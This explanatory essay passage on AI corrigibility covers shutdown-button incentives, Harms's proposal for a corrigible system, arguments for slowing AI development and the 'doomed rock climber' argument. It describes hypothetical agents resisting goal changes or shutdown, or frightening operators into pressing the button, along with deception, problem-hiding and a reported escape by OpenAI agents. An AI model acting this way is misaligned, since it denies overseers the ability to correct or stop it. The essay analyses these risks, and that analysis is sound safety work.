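Designers could avoid most of these difficulties if the AI system helped them to correct it. A system is *corrigible* if it accepts correction, modification and shutdown by its operators. A system with a fixed goal has a reason not to be corrigible, whatever the goal is. Suppose an agent's only aim is to produce steel, and it expects to make 100 tonnes if left alone but 20 if its operators change its aim to making glass. The agent judges the change by its present goal, so even without fear or any dislike of its operators, it has a reason to prevent the change if doing so means losing less than 80 tonnes of steel.

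*Corrigibility* (Soares and colleagues, 2015) shows why it is hard to make an agent safe by rewarding it for shutting down when someone presses a button. Suppose the agent values continuing to make steel at 100. If it values shutdown at 60, it will protect its steel production from the button. If it values shutdown at 140, it has reason to get the button pressed, perhaps by frightening its operators. Setting the value at exactly 100 makes the agent indifferent between the two, but then it has no reason to keep the button working or to build one into a successor.

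Max Harms, an alignment researcher, has proposed training a system whose only goal is corrigibility. In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (Harms, 2025), he considers whether developers could start with a partly corrigible system and improve it step by step. He imagines an AI called Yunna, comparable to a thousand very intelligent people working together quickly. Her developers have trained her on many examples of accepting correction and reporting her own faults. Some examples are wrong, so she behaves well in familiar situations but might not in unfamiliar ones. Specialists watch her reasoning, probe her internal states and try to trick her into misbehaving.

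Harms hopes that a partly corrigible system would help make itself fully corrigible. A system that mostly wants its operators to be able to correct it would look for its own faults and report them, which would counter problem-hiding. He also thinks corrigibility is a simpler target than human values as a whole, so careful researchers might work out what it requires by studying Yunna's mistakes.

Harms still puts the chance of success at only about 11 percent, an estimate he describes as thinking out loud. He gives a 25 percent chance that a jump in capability ruins the plan, 50 percent for deception and 70 percent for confusion about what corrigibility means. The chance of avoiding all three is 0.75 × 0.5 × 0.3, or about 0.11, if the dangers are independent. If they tended to occur in the same projects, the chance could be as high as 30 percent. But the story also assumes that a wise and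 honest person is in charge and that there is no pressure from competitors, and both assumptions may be false for real developers. Harms thinks trying to build a corrigible superintelligence would be reckless.

One commenter objected that training rewards a system for what it produces, so it can select for text that sounds like an honest search for faults without selecting for the search itself. Harms compared the problem to teaching algebra. A student who passes a few tests may have learned only tricks, but if she also does well on harder questions and essays while teachers check for cheating, it becomes increasingly likely that she understands. Someone could answer that testing a skill is easier than testing a motive, especially in a student who knows she is being watched. Harms accepts that such tests are imperfect but thinks they still provide evidence. The commenter disagreed, arguing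 that people who rely on an indirect measure are often so wrong about what it measures that they would do better to ignore it.

The experiments on hidden faults give each of them some support, since some corrections only looked successful while others carried over to new situations. Harms also makes a narrower point that holds despite the objection. His plan needs Yunna to behave corrigibly only in the laboratory while researchers study her, a situation close to the one she trained for. The danger would come if her abilities, or her understanding of that situation, changed before they finished.

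### More time between tries

Researchers need time for such work, which is one argument for slowing AI development. A slower pace would allow more learning before the first critical try, though it would not give humanity a second. Suppose the first system able to take over is four generations away, and it takes six months to find a fault, understand it and change the design. If each generation takes three months, developers have a year, enough for two rounds of learning. If each takes nine months, they have three years, enough for six.

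In the earlier example of safe tests, where half of each lesson carries over, two rounds would lower the risk from 0.8 to 0.45, and six rounds would lower it to 0.14. If 0.3 of the original 0.8 came from faults that no safe test can reveal, waiting for six rounds instead of two would lower the total risk only from 0.58 to 0.39. As with option value, the benefit of waiting depends on what people learn in the meantime.

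Anthropic's Amodei argued for slowing down in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed placing outside evaluators inside AI companies, coordinating the pace of progress across the industry and seeking cooperation between countries. Tom's Hardware reported in *Top AI labs reportedly planning for catastrophic AI event fallout* that the heads of OpenAI and SpaceXAI have also agreed that safety requires a slowdown, although it was unclear what they had done about it. Several companies have paused some training on their own, as OpenAI did after its agents escaped.

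The main objection is that a company or country that slows down alone may hand the lead to someone less careful. The UK government rejected calls for an AI kill switch in September 2026. The title of Hale (2026), *You're still going to be steamrolled by the super intelligences*, reflects the worry that systems built in the United States would still exist even if the UK had such a switch.

In the example, suppose the first company to reach the dangerous level decides the outcome, and a careless rival, now behind, would fail with probability 0.8. A careful company that slows down cuts its own risk from 0.45 to 0.14, but it raises the risk for everyone if the rival then has more than about a 47 percent chance of overtaking it. A company with a large lead could therefore slow down alone without raising the overall risk, while companies that are nearly level would need an agreement.

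An enforceable agreement looks distant. Tom's Hardware reports that the White House has preferred to let companies promise to police themselves, and the US Senate blocked an attempt to fast-track one of the emergency shutdown bills. RAND's *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* describes a survey of 24 American experts who doubted that most such measures were feasible or even desirable, and became more sceptical over its three rounds. But the survey took place in early 2025, before the escapes of 2026 made the danger more concrete.

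Others see no need to restrict the pace. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right that organisations adopt AI slowly, society already has the time that a slowdown would provide. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) argues that the United States should become resilient and keep its options open, whatever course AI development takes. *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance* (Jackson, 2026) likewise treats resilience as part of competing well, because damaging AI incidents may become a lasting problem. Resilience is compatible with a slower pace and needs less agreement between rivals. But protecting power grids and training emergency staff takes years, so supporters of resilience also have a reason to want more time.

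### The doomed rock climber

The philosophers Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne argue in *AI Safety* that delaying a failure could be worse than doing nothing. They imagine watching a rock climber who is certain to fall. Four feet up, she asks for chalk for her grip. It would be wrong to give it to her, because the chalk would help her climb higher without preventing the fall, and she would break her neck instead of a few bones.

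Safety work on AI may be like the chalk, according to an argument that Cappelen and colleagues offer as a puzzle. The first premise is that an AI system will eventually cause a disaster, which they define as an event that kills at least 10,000 people. The second is that the disaster will probably be worse the more powerful AI is when it happens, and the third is that safety work makes AI likely to be more powerful by then. The fourth is that nobody should do what they expect to make things worse. It follows that nobody should do the safety work. Cappelen and colleagues ask people who reject this conclusion to say which premise is false.

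A small model shows how much the expected damage depends on how certain failure is. Suppose damage grows as the square of an AI system's generation, so that a failure does 1 unit of damage in the first generation, 4 in the second and 9 in the third. The table gives the expected damage from the first failure.

| Chance of failure in each generation | If development never stops | If it stops after five generations |
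|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | 4.4 |
| 0.25 | 28 | 5.9 |
| 0.05 | 780 | 2.4 |

If development never stops, a failure is certain eventually, and better safety work makes the first failure worse. If development stops after five generations, halving the risk still does slightly more harm than good, but cutting it to a tenth of its original level is clearly worthwhile. Safety work that only halves the risk can therefore backfire in the way Cappelen and colleagues describe, but very effective work combined with a limit on how far development goes does not.

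They doubt that safety will improve faster than danger, as they expect some people to reply. They argue that safety depends on fallible people and equipment, and that near-perfect safety requires precision while destruction does not. Even if AI helped the defenders as much as it increased the danger, the balance would fluctuate, and one bad moment with a very powerful system would be enough to cause a catastrophe. These are good reasons to doubt that safety could hold forever, but they count for less if developers need it to hold for only a few more generations of AI systems, or until they have a system that can reliably align the next one.

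Another reply is that people learn from failures. Cappelen and colleagues answer that if chalk makes one climb worse, it makes every climb worse, so looking at many climbs changes nothing. But this assumes that every climb is certain to end in a fall, which anyone who thinks climbers learn from earlier falls would deny. The argument also counts only the first disaster, and one of their own examples shows how this can mislead. A terrorist plans to blow up a village, then a town, then a city, and you can save only the village. If you save it, the first successful attack will be the larger one on the town, yet saving it is plainly right. They respond that with AI, the later disasters might not happen if the small ones do, and preventing the small ones might bring the later ones closer by attracting more investment.

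People can also try to limit the damage from an AI failure. Cappelen and colleagues doubt that this would be enough, since damage is harder to undo than to cause and deaths can't be reversed. But they compare AI development to a rock climb, and concede that handles fixed to the rock might be a good idea. The climber could use them to climb and also grab them as she fell, so she might fall from higher up and still be hurt less.

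The distinction between chalk and handles helps in judging actual safety measures. Training that removes only the faults people notice is close to chalk, because it makes a model seem fit for more powerful uses but doesn't help once the model fails. Being able to shut down a power plant by hand still helps after a failure, and so would having a system that remained corrigible when its other aims turned out to be wrong. Cappelen and colleagues mention bans on some kinds of AI research and restrictions on hardware among the argument's possible implications. Either would keep the climber low and so limit how far there is to fall, but the argument gives no special reason to abandon safety work in favour of such measures.
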